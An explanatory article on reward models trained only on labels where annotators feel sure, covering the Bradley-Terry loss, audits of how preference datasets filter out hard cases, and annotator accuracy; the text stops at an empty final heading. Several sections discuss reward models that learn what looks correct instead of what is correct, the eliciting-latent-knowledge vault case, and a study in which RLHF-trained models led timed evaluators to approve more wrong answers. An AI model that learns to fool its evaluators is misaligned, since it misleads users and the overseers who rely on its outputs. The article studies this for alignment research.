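# Reward models trained only where humans feel sure, and how they behave elsewhere

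## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what confident labels leave undetermined

A reward model learns from human judgements to score an AI system's output. Developers of language models use one when they cannot write down a rule for the quality they want, such as faithfulness in a summary or soundness in advice. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the reward model to predict those choices. They then use its scores to train another model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

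RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work done on a language model after it has learned from a large amount of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it alongside a newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Reward models are therefore used mostly for tasks without such a check, where human judgement is the main signal.

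For some pairs of answers, nearly everyone sees at once which is better, while for others people guess. A developer who wants clean data has good reason to keep only the clear pairs. But the trained reward model will also score outputs that nobody could judge, which are the ones for which people most need help. No label covered such outputs, so their scores are extrapolations that depend on how the network generalizes.

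### From a pair of answers to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In the standard design Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with one small extra layer. The language model processes the prompt and a response together, and the extra layer turns that model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r.

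The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as a pulls ahead. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable, which comes to minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

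loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network gives response a a score of 1.2 and response b a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person prefers a is sigmoid(0.8), about 69%. The loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37, if the annotator chose a, and −log(0.31), or 1.17, if the annotator chose b. Either way, the next training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the prediction was worse. Once the chosen response leads by 4 points, the loss is 0.018 and the pair has almost no further influence on training.

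The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score has no natural zero. A response with a high score should be preferred to lower-scoring answers to the same prompt, but it is not necessarily good.

Some data sets also record ties. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives a slightly more general loss, following a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors. The label assigns all the probability to the preferred option, or half to each if the judge has no preference or finds them equal. The loss for an evenly split label is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on it pulls the scores together. This is right when the two answers are equally good, but if the judge missed a flaw in one of them, it trains the network to ignore that flaw.

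Related designs include the outcome reward model, which learns from single answers labeled correct or incorrect, and the process reward model, which learns from labels on each step of a chain of reasoning. Both still need a person or an automated system to identify which answers or steps are right.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n, they draw n outputs from the model they want to improve (the policy), score them all and keep the top one; the policy does not change. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and training shifts the policy towards outputs that score higher. Both methods search for high scores, so they tend to find any places where the scores are wrong. Pushed too far, the search produces overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

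### What an unsure label can mean

An annotator who clicks "not sure" may be in any of three situations, and the click looks the same in all of them.

The two responses may be about equally good. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, hired labelers picked the best of four continuations. Many of the continuations were similar because they came from the same policy, and labelers often disagreed even when they understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent. If the options really are equally good, the choice matters little. But similar responses can still differ in quality, as when two programs differ by one character and only one of them crashes.

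Or people may want different things. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply is blunt (practise, sleep, stop overthinking it) and another is warm and slower to get to the point. No expert could say which is better without knowing the user, and more careful annotators would not supply that information. Zhou and Li (2026) argue in *RMGAP* that the usual tests of reward models miss these differences because they assume one universal preference. They built a test with varied preferences, and the best of 24 reward models reached 49.27% best-of-n accuracy on it.

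In the remaining situation, one response is better, but the available annotators cannot reliably tell which. Only this situation counts as a hard case here. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal and co-authors, attributes such failures to gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases, among other factors. The remedy depends on whether the annotator lacks evidence or cannot interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), describes a drone that streams its camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. The operator sees all the data but cannot interpret the range-finder's, so an extra camera would not help. An annotator who lacks the source document behind a summary, however, may need only that document.

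Confident labels can also be wrong. A label counts as confident if its annotator reported being sure or several annotators agreed on it, but five hurried annotators can all miss the same invented citation and agree on the wrong label. Singhal and co-authors note that reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to its factual accuracy, and they name unreliable feedback as a major reason. Dropping unsure labels leaves annotators' confident errors in the training data.

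### Two rules that fit the same pairs

Suppose that every confident label is correct. A developer has 1,000 preference pairs of answers to technical questions. In each pair, the better answer is correct and looks correct, and the worse one is wrong in a way that even a hurried reader catches. A network could learn at least two rules that fit all 1,000 pairs. It could give the higher score to the answer that is correct, or to the answer that looks correct to a hurried reader.

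Next come 100 hard pairs. Here the annotators do no better than a coin, which is to say that the look of an answer has nothing to do with whether it is correct. So in about 50 of the pairs the correct answer happens also to look better, and in the other 50 the wrong one does. If each rule puts 4 points between the two answers in a pair, the results are these:

| Rule | Correct on 1,000 confident pairs | Training loss per pair | Correct on 100 hard pairs |
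|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 1,000 | 0.018 | 100 |
| The answer looks correct to a hurried reader | 1,000 | 0.018 | 50 |

Another 10,000 pairs chosen in the same way would not break the tie. Testing on held-back pairs would not break it either, because those pairs went through the same selection. Even on all 1,100 pairs, the second rule would be right 1,050 times, or 95% of the time, and a busy team could easily mistake it for a good reward model. The figure of 50 applies only if nobody is trying to fool the reader. If a policy has learned to make its outputs convincing, the wrong answer may look better more than half the time.

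If two rules otherwise fit the labels equally well, a few confident errors can make the wrong one fit better. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong because the annotators were sure of an answer that looked right but wasn't. The looks-correct rule still fits every label, so its average loss stays at 0.018. The correctness rule disagrees with the labels on those 20 pairs, with a loss of about 4.02 on each, which raises its average to 0.098, more than five times as high. Random errors would raise both rules' losses about equally. Errors with a pattern do more harm because a network can learn the pattern.

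Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the same point with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and predicts what the camera will show after each plan. The developers also train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple episodes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering with the camera is obvious, so the human answers are reliable. One possible reporter translates what the system has worked out about the vault into plain language. Another gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. On the simple episodes, both give the same answers and so have the same loss. When a cleverer plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the first reports the theft, while the second says the diamond is still there.

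Friedl and colleagues have since turned the argument into theorems. In their example, which is close to the one above, a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts, and is then given code whose bugs the engineer would miss. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in its environment, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents *may* produce an evaluation simulator.

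The second result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that training is indifferent among the functions that fit the data. In practice, a given network trained in a given way will favour some of these functions over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the right rule, only that if it does, something other than the confident labels selected that rule.

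In an earlier forum post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gave reasons why a model might learn to report honestly and reasons why it might instead learn to predict what people would say. There may be a simple route from a model's picture of the world to an honest report of it, which would make honest reporting the natural thing to learn. But a model that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, whereas it might have to build the honest route from scratch. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously because a reward model usually starts out as a language model, with a vast amount of human reaction in its training text. A reward model could also learn some other rule. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found reward models that favoured responses resembling internet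 text, which nobody had set out to teach them.

### Where the strategy comes from, and the case for it

Nobody seems to claim to have invented the idea of training only where people are sure. In his post, Christiano calls picking the questions that humans can answer reliably and training on those the "naive training strategy", and says it is not novel. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues treated it as the baseline to try first, under the heading "generalize from easy questions to hard questions". Clymer and colleagues applied it to reward models. They wrote that developers might fine-tune on a restricted set of high-confidence examples and rely on favourable generalization, so that a reward model trained on requests for a healthy grocery list would also judge attempts to "make sweeping advances in AI safety research". In 2024 Singhal and co-authors listed asking annotators only easy questions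 among the current proposals for dealing with unreliable feedback. In a talk that year, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike treated generalizing from well-supervised tasks as one of two broad approaches to supervising AI on hard tasks, alongside scalable oversight, which means training AI systems to help people judge.

The simplest argument for training only on confident labels is that the other labels are unreliable. In the vault example, people would often answer wrongly about a plan they didn't understand, and more data wouldn't fix this if they all made the same mistake.

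A stronger argument for leaving out the hard pairs is that their labels could reward the wrong behavior. If annotators had to choose on the 100 hard pairs and went by looks, the looks-correct rule would fit all 1,100 labels. The correctness rule would miss 50, and its average loss would rise to 0.20, eleven times that of the looks-correct rule. The two rules fit the confident labels equally well, but adding the forced guesses would favor the rule that rewards fooling the judge, and a policy trained against such a reward model would learn to do that. On this view, leaving out the hard pairs avoids harm, but any benefit depends on the network's inductive bias favoring the correctness rule.

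There is some reason to hope that a model trained only where humans feel sure will also answer correctly elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first, though they later rejected the strategy as insufficient. They reasoned that the system has already had to understand the situation in order to predict it, so translating that understanding may be the easiest way to answer. From years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way of getting this kind of generalization. There is also experimental support. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a 2024 conference paper, reports that a reward model trained on easier mathematics problems (levels 1 to 3) can usefully score solutions to harder ones (levels 4 and 5).

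Christiano and colleagues also describe a stricter version, meant to keep out confident errors. The judge compares each answer with an alternative and penalizes it only if it is unambiguously worse; otherwise the judge abstains and the loss is zero. An AI critic can point out how the judge might be mistaken, and frequent abstention does no harm as long as enough confident verdicts remain. The tolerance for error shrinks as the data grow. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, an error rate well under 1 in 10,000 is safe, but for a billion examples they mention one error in a billion. They acknowledge that most answers are never unambiguously worse than an alternative, so most comparisons provide no training signal. For example, if the diamond did stay in the room, it is unclear whether giving that outcome a 10% chance is unambiguously worse than giving it a 90% chance.

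### The case against it

The main objection holds even if every label is correct, because reward models that differ elsewhere can fit the confident labels equally well. Christiano wrote that he had traditionally avoided the naive strategy, largely because he feared it would produce a model that games its training signal. Singhal and co-authors raise a practical objection, doubting that training on easy questions alone is workable at scale. As policies improve, more of their outputs fall where annotators are unsure, so the confident pairs represent less of what the reward model has to score. In 2024 Leike thought that hired annotators could usually still tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one, but he expected that to end.

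How much the tie matters depends on the standard of proof. Christiano and colleagues work on the worst case, so they drop a method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails. They want a method that still works for systems far more capable than people, and by that standard the vault example is enough to reject the strategy. A developer choosing between two reward models today needs to know how often training on confident pairs produces the looks-correct rule in the kinds of networks now in use, and a thought experiment cannot show that. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another forum post from the same discussion, makes this point and calls for experiments to test whether models trained to be honest where people can check the answer stay honest where they cannot.

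## Find out which cases were left out of the training data

A file of finished preference pairs shows only the pairs that survived. To find the rest, an auditor has to start at the other end. That means drawing a random sample of cases from the intended use, following each one towards the training file, and noting where it drops out and why. Many drop out at a selection filter, which is any rule or habit that decides which judged cases enter the data. Others disappear before anybody judges them. There are six places to look:

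1. **Prompts.** Find out who wrote or chose them, and which lengths, languages and subjects the collection rules excluded.
2. **Skipping.** Ask what annotators could pass over, what the instructions told them to pass over, and whether the software logged it.
3. **"Cannot judge" answers.** Check whether the form offered one, and what became of the pairs that received it.
4. **Ties and weak preferences.** Find the lowest strength of preference that still counted.
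5. **Agreement thresholds.** Get the individual votes as well as the final label.
6. **Filtering by a model.** Get the model, its threshold and the pairs it rejected.

### Cases that nobody judges

For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses to it. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they used this simple comparison mainly to get more varied prompts. But people seldom write questions about subjects they know nothing about, so prompts collected this way probably lean towards subjects the annotators can judge.

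When annotators write their own prompts, the kind of question also depends on who is judging the answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more niche questions than other users and are also more inclined to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on everyone's choices cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the expert's own taste. An auditor should therefore ask whether the team recorded each annotator's expertise and whether it assigned any prompts at random.

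Length limits are easier to spot. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of preference strength, used a public data set called MultiPref but excluded every pair with a text longer than 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). This cut the data by only 6%, from 10,461 pairs to 9,846, but the excluded pairs are unlikely to be a random sample because long answers usually take more work to check.

### What happens to "I can't tell"

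In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded "equal" as a label split evenly between the two clips, and left pairs that people could not compare out of the database.

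This design at least separates two answers that many later designs merge. But anyone who has only the database cannot tell how often the contractors answered "unable to compare". The loss may not have mattered much for clips that took three to five seconds to judge. For two long technical responses, though, "unable to compare" is the best available marker of a hard case, and deleting it removes the list of cases on which the reward model will have to extrapolate.

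Some forms have no separate option for annotators who can't tell which response is better. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a platform for collecting human feedback, lets annotators record that the first clip is better, that the second is better, or that they are equal. An annotator who can't tell has to guess or enter a tie. The weakest option on Llama 2's scale was "negligibly better / unsure", which also gives uncertainty the same label as a very slight preference. In both designs the hard cases stay in the data, but nobody can identify them afterwards.

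Other rules remove whole prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open data set, leaves out a sample if even one annotator marked it "Neither response is valid". Prompts on which both responses fail are likely to be difficult. Annotators for its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), had instructions to skip anything containing personally identifiable information. That is a good reason to skip a sample, but if users will later ask for help with letters and medical records, it can still leave a coverage gap, a part of the range of use with few or no labels.

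### Ties, weak preferences and disagreement

Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and kept all four strengths of preference. It added a margin to the loss, so that training asked for a larger lead when the annotator had reported a stronger preference:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin)

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Touvron and colleagues then reported how often each agreed with the annotators on held-back pairs, separately for each strength:

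| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

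In the "unsure" column, all four results are close to a coin toss. Either the reward models failed there or the labels were mostly guesses, and we can't tell which by measuring agreement with those same labels. In the last row, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% overall but 80.7% on the clearest pairs, so testing it only on those pairs would have inflated its reported accuracy. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the more distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. That is reasonable where the other pairs really are about equal in quality, but less so where one answer is much better and the annotator couldn't see it.

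Meta also excluded from the Llama 2 safety data every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. The published shares (18% with only the chosen response safe, 47% with both safe, 35% with both unsafe) add up to 100% without these pairs, so readers cannot tell how many it excluded.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta again asked annotators to rate their preferences on four levels of strength. It trained only on pairs where they rated one response "significantly better" or "better", discarded the rest as pairs of similar responses, and dropped the margin. But a weak preference is poor evidence that two responses are similar. A reader may only slightly prefer one of two completely different long proofs, even if only one is valid.

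Other developers made similar choices. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines the public documentation of six families of language models using ten questions, one of them about filtering. OpenAI encouraged the labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to record ties, then dropped the ties when it trained the reward model. In 2022, Anthropic used only comparisons where the recorded preference was stronger than the weakest option available. An auditor needs to know how much data such filtering removes before asking whether it helps.

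Filtering out uncertain cases can remove a lot of data. In the MultiPref data, 26.32% of annotations were ties, and *ResponseRank* excluded them from both training and testing. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of how reward models perform when the data changes, also starts by removing pairs with equal scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in a data set with four annotators per pair, the annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs. That figure excludes pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, so requiring unanimity would remove even more.

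The two HelpSteer data sets use a subtler rule. They collect up to five annotations per sample and keep the three that agree most. Suppose votes run from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), and five people vote −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, which looks like a moderate consensus for B, although two of the five clearly preferred A. *HelpSteer2*'s filters removed about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also leaves a sample out of reward model training if the three closest votes still lie more than two points apart. The stated reason is that the task may be overly subjective or that annotators may have missed something important, and the second reason describes a hard case. The public release includes the excluded samples, so an auditor can read them.

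### When another model does the filtering

Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, collected 40 million preference pairs and trained its main reward models on 26 million of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two automatic checks. In the first, the best reward model so far scores both responses in a pair. If it gives the labelled winner a probability above 0.5, the pair stays unchanged. Otherwise a group of language models judges the pair after seeing similar pairs with human labels. For the second, the team trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A pair passes only if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

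For an experimental version, the team took pairs from the 14 million it had rejected, swapped winner and loser, and trained on those too. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests many of the swaps corrected mistakes, at least on the kinds of pairs that benchmarks contain.

Filtering can do harm when the label is right and the filtering model is wrong. Suppose experts had labelled all 100 hard pairs from the earlier example correctly. A filtering model that has learned to prefer whatever looks correct would disagree with 50 of those labels. If the filter drops these 50 pairs, it removes the only ones from which a new model could have learned the difference between the two rules. If it swaps their labels, the new model will be trained on the wrong rule. Skywork's human labels reduce this risk, because its annotators had to use a search engine for factual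 claims and have code executed to check it. Even so, an auditor should have an expert read a random sample of the rejected pairs.

Meta filtered the code examples it used to train Llama 3, which were answers for the model to imitate rather than preference pairs. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored each example for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the challenging prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed.

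### What published records show

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has an unusually complete record. The study asked 87 people whether they preferred a chatbot's answers with or without access to stored memories about them. A language model first cut 100 candidate pairs per participant to the 15 with the largest differences that came from those memories. The judgements then shrank as follows:

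| Step | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected, without repeats | | 972 |
| Incomplete pairs, failed attention checks, abnormal behaviour | 151 | 821 |
| Ties | 148 | 673 |
| "Slightly better" | 382 | 291 |

The reward model's reported accuracy of 72.8% applies to the 30% of judgements in which people had a strong preference, on pairs that a language model had picked for being different. The researchers dropped the slight preferences because of a test in which ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. The participants chose the same side for 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%). With so few repeats, chance could produce a gap of that size.

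*MAPES* (2026) shows why an auditor should count the rows in a data set instead of relying on a description. One passage of its appendix describes filtering UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, from 55,000 pairs to 36,000. The next passage reports that the released code leaves 43,080 pairs after the first step and 21,828 after the second. The second step removes almost half of the remaining pairs by discarding those whose chosen response did not score higher on any of four qualities, such as truthfulness.

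An outsider can't do even this much for most commercial models. Chalkidis found nothing about filtering preference data in the documentation of Google's Gemini and Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, nothing further from OpenAI after InstructGPT, and, for Llama 4, only a vague remark about classifiers.

### When reweighting can repair the data

Once the counts are known, a natural repair is to let the under-represented cases count for more in the loss. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, set out the method and its conditions. Each kept case gets this weight:

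weight = P(kept) / P(kept | this kind of case)

Suppose annotators judged 1,000 pairs about recipes and 1,000 about medicine, and 800 of the recipe pairs and 200 of the medicine pairs reached the training data. Half of all pairs were kept, so each recipe pair gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each medicine pair gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Each topic then counts as 500 pairs, which restores the original equal split.

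Reweighting works if selection depended only on a recorded feature, here the topic, and every kind of case had some chance of being included. Both conditions hold if the team ran short of money and used every fifth medical pair. Suppose instead that the team kept the 200 medical pairs because annotators could see the mistake in them. The counts and weights would be the same, but the weights would make 200 easy medical pairs count as 500 easy ones. The other 800 would still be missing, and no weighting of the pairs that were kept can show how people who understood the missing ones would have judged them. An auditor therefore needs to know why pairs were left out, as well as how many.

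If no cases of some kind survived, the formula divides by zero. If 2 out of 1,000 survived, each stands in for 500, so one wrong label counts 500 times. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the errors can become excessively large when selection is strong. The weights are also estimates. Cortes and colleagues bounded the harm from errors in them for certain well-behaved methods, such as support vector regression, but those bounds don't cover the large neural networks now used as reward models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies weighting to reward models and derives its own error bound.

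Even a perfect balance of topics may not be enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, under their assumptions, preferences about unseen texts can be worked out if every combination of the features that matter occurs in the data. If two features always occur together, their effects cannot be separated. In the earlier example's 1,000 confident pairs, being correct and looking correct always occurred together, so no set of weights can distinguish between the two rules.

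Another approach is to model how cases are selected. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use actions such as copying an answer, which users do only if they are both satisfied and inclined to copy. Their method estimates both probabilities. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with an answer. If 10% of satisfied users copy answers in casual chat, a user who didn't copy the answer still has a 78% chance of having been satisfied. If 90% of satisfied users copy answers to factual questions, that chance is 29%.

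The method is unbiased if these estimates are right, but the copy rate gives only the product of the two probabilities. An 8% copy rate could mean that users are satisfied 80% of the time and copy 10% of the responses they like, or that they are satisfied 10% of the time and copy 80% of those responses. To tell which is true, the developer needs other data, such as answers from a random sample of users asked directly. The researchers tested the method on existing preference data with simulated copying, so they knew the true preferences, which a developer with real logs would not know.

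### What a unanimity rule does to the scores

Suppose five annotators vote independently on each pair and the team keeps only unanimous pairs. If 60% of people prefer A, all five choose A with probability 0.6^5 = 0.0778 and all five choose B with probability 0.4^5 = 0.0102. The team keeps the pair 8.8% of the time, and A wins in 0.0778 / 0.0880 = 88.4% of those cases.

| People who prefer A | Pair survives | A wins among survivors |
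|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 60% | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| 70% | 17.0% | 98.6% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | over 99.99% |

The rule makes close calls rare, because a pair on which 95% of people prefer the same answer is almost nine times as likely to survive as one split 60–40. It also makes the remaining close calls look far more decisive than they were. If 60% of people prefer answer A but B is really better, the rule raises the share of wrong labels on such pairs from 60% to 88.4%.

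The size of the distortion follows from the odds. With n voters and a share p who prefer A, the pair ends up with a label for A with probability p^n and a label for B with probability (1 − p)^n. Among survivors, then:

log-odds of A = log(p^n / (1 − p)^n) = n × log(p / (1 − p))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so a reward model that fits the surviving pairs learns differences n times too large, or five times here. The order of the answers stays the same, so picking the highest-scoring of several answers would give the same result. But the predicted probabilities are far too extreme. And if a policy is trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the reward counts five times as much relative to that penalty as intended.

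Weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance of being kept doesn't undo this, because selection depended on the votes, which are what the model is supposed to learn. Of 1,000 pairs like the 60% one, 88 are kept, about 78 labeled A and 10 labeled B. Multiplying by 1 / 0.088 brings the total back to 1,000, but with 884 labeled A where there should be 600.

The simple remedy is to keep all 5,000 individual votes, of which about 3,000 favour A. If only the unanimous pairs were kept, one could divide the score differences by n, but this assumes that the annotators voted independently. If all five had the same training and always voted alike, every pair would be unanimous and the right divisor would be 1. Real annotators are probably somewhere in between, and the unanimous pairs alone aren't enough to work out where.

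### The table to fill in

The audit should end with counts for each combination of topic and difficulty. Difficulty needs a measure that does not come from the annotators' own confidence or agreement, since the filters already select on those. An expert's estimate of how long a proper check would take is one option. The numbers below are invented:

| Topic and difficulty | Sampled from use | Never judged (not shown, skipped, "cannot judge") | Judged | Dropped: tie or weak preference | Dropped: disagreement | Dropped: model filter | Kept |
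|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, easy | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 650 |
| Medical advice, hard | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 250 | 250 | 60 | 40 |
| Code review, easy | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 700 |
| Code review, hard | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 120 | 130 | 50 | 0 |

A real audit should split the "never judged" column into one column for each of the three reasons. A team that looked only at topics here would see 690 medical pairs and 700 code pairs and conclude that the data were balanced. Weighting could make the 40 hard medical pairs count for more, but those pairs stayed in the data because annotators agreed on them and felt sure, so they are probably the easiest of the hard ones. The data contain no hard code reviews to weight, so every score the reward model gives to one is an extrapolation.

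## Check that the confident labels are correct

Labels that pass every filter can still be wrong. For example, five hurried annotators might all miss the same invented citation and feel certain about the wrong choice, so the pair would pass filters for both confidence and agreement.

A developer can measure confidence by asking annotators how sure they are, and agreement by comparing their votes. Measuring accuracy takes more work because it requires reference labels from a source more reliable than the ordinary annotator, such as an expert, an answer key or a test suite.

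### What agreement shows

Raw agreement looks better than it is, since two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they choose by coin flip. If two annotators disagree on 32.4% of pairs, and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.324 / 0.5, or about 0.35.

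Those are roughly the figures in *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), a study that built data for testing AI evaluators. The researchers told customer-service agents to perform well, acceptably or badly on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. They then paired two records of the same task and labelled as better the one whose agent had been told to perform better. Six people, in two panels of three, judged 150 of these pairs without seeing the labels and rated their certainty in each choice as guessing (0), leaning (1) or certain (2).

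Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. So the annotators agreed more when they were all certain, but an alpha of 0.545 implies that they still split two to one on about a third of those pairs.

The comparisons between pairs of annotators are easier to interpret. Both annotators said they were certain in 176 of these comparisons, but they chose different records in 39 of them (22%). If each question has one right answer, one annotator was wrong in each of those 39, so at least 39 of the 352 certain judgements (11%) were errors. The error rate could be much higher, because two people who agree can both be wrong. Some of the disagreements about friendliness and clarity may instead reflect differences in taste.

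Chang and colleagues also filtered the pairs with two language models, keeping a pair only if both models preferred the record labelled as better. This left 104 of the 150:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Label matches the human majority | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| Annotators' agreement with one another (alpha) | 0.350 | 0.383 |
| Mean confidence, from 0 to 2 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

The filter made the labels agree with people more often but hardly changed how sure people felt. Of the 36 pairs that the first language model rejected, the human majority supported the label in only 14. Mean confidence on those pairs was 1.49, the same as on the pairs it kept, so a team filtering on confidence would have had no reason to single them out. The sample is small, though, and the study could have missed a difference in confidence of less than about 0.2 points.

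None of these figures measures accuracy. The label records the agent's instructions, and an agent with better instructions doesn't always do better work. Of the 1,000 pairs in the full data set, 329 concerned solving the customer's problem, and automatic checks gave both records the same score in 271 of those 329.

### How often timed evaluators are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements with reference labels before and after reinforcement learning. They used two tasks:

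- **Reading.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who had the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The reference labels came from three to five readers without a time limit.
- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on tests of their own. The reference label was the result of a full test suite, with 34 tests on average.

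The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models in turn, one learned from earlier human judgements of such arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests in the suite, which imitated the students' habit of writing a few simple ones. The evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them:

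| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The students spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. One evaluator was 100% sure that a faulty program was correct. It passed all four tests the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite.

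Evaluators rated their confidence on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. After the model was trained, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence on the reading task. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the student evaluators knew the problems were difficult.

Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, and the students' pay shows why. A judgement made at 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, one made at 75% earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. A student with no idea could therefore expect an average of $5 from claiming 100% confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and a team that does the same will collect confident labels from people who are guessing.

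Another payment rule would reward honesty. It pays $10 × (1 − (1 − q)²), where q is the probability the annotator gave to the answer that turns out to be right. Someone who is guessing gets $7.50 for saying 50%, but can expect only $5 from claiming certainty. Calculating these payments requires reference labels for at least a random sample of the pairs.

### The dispute over that study

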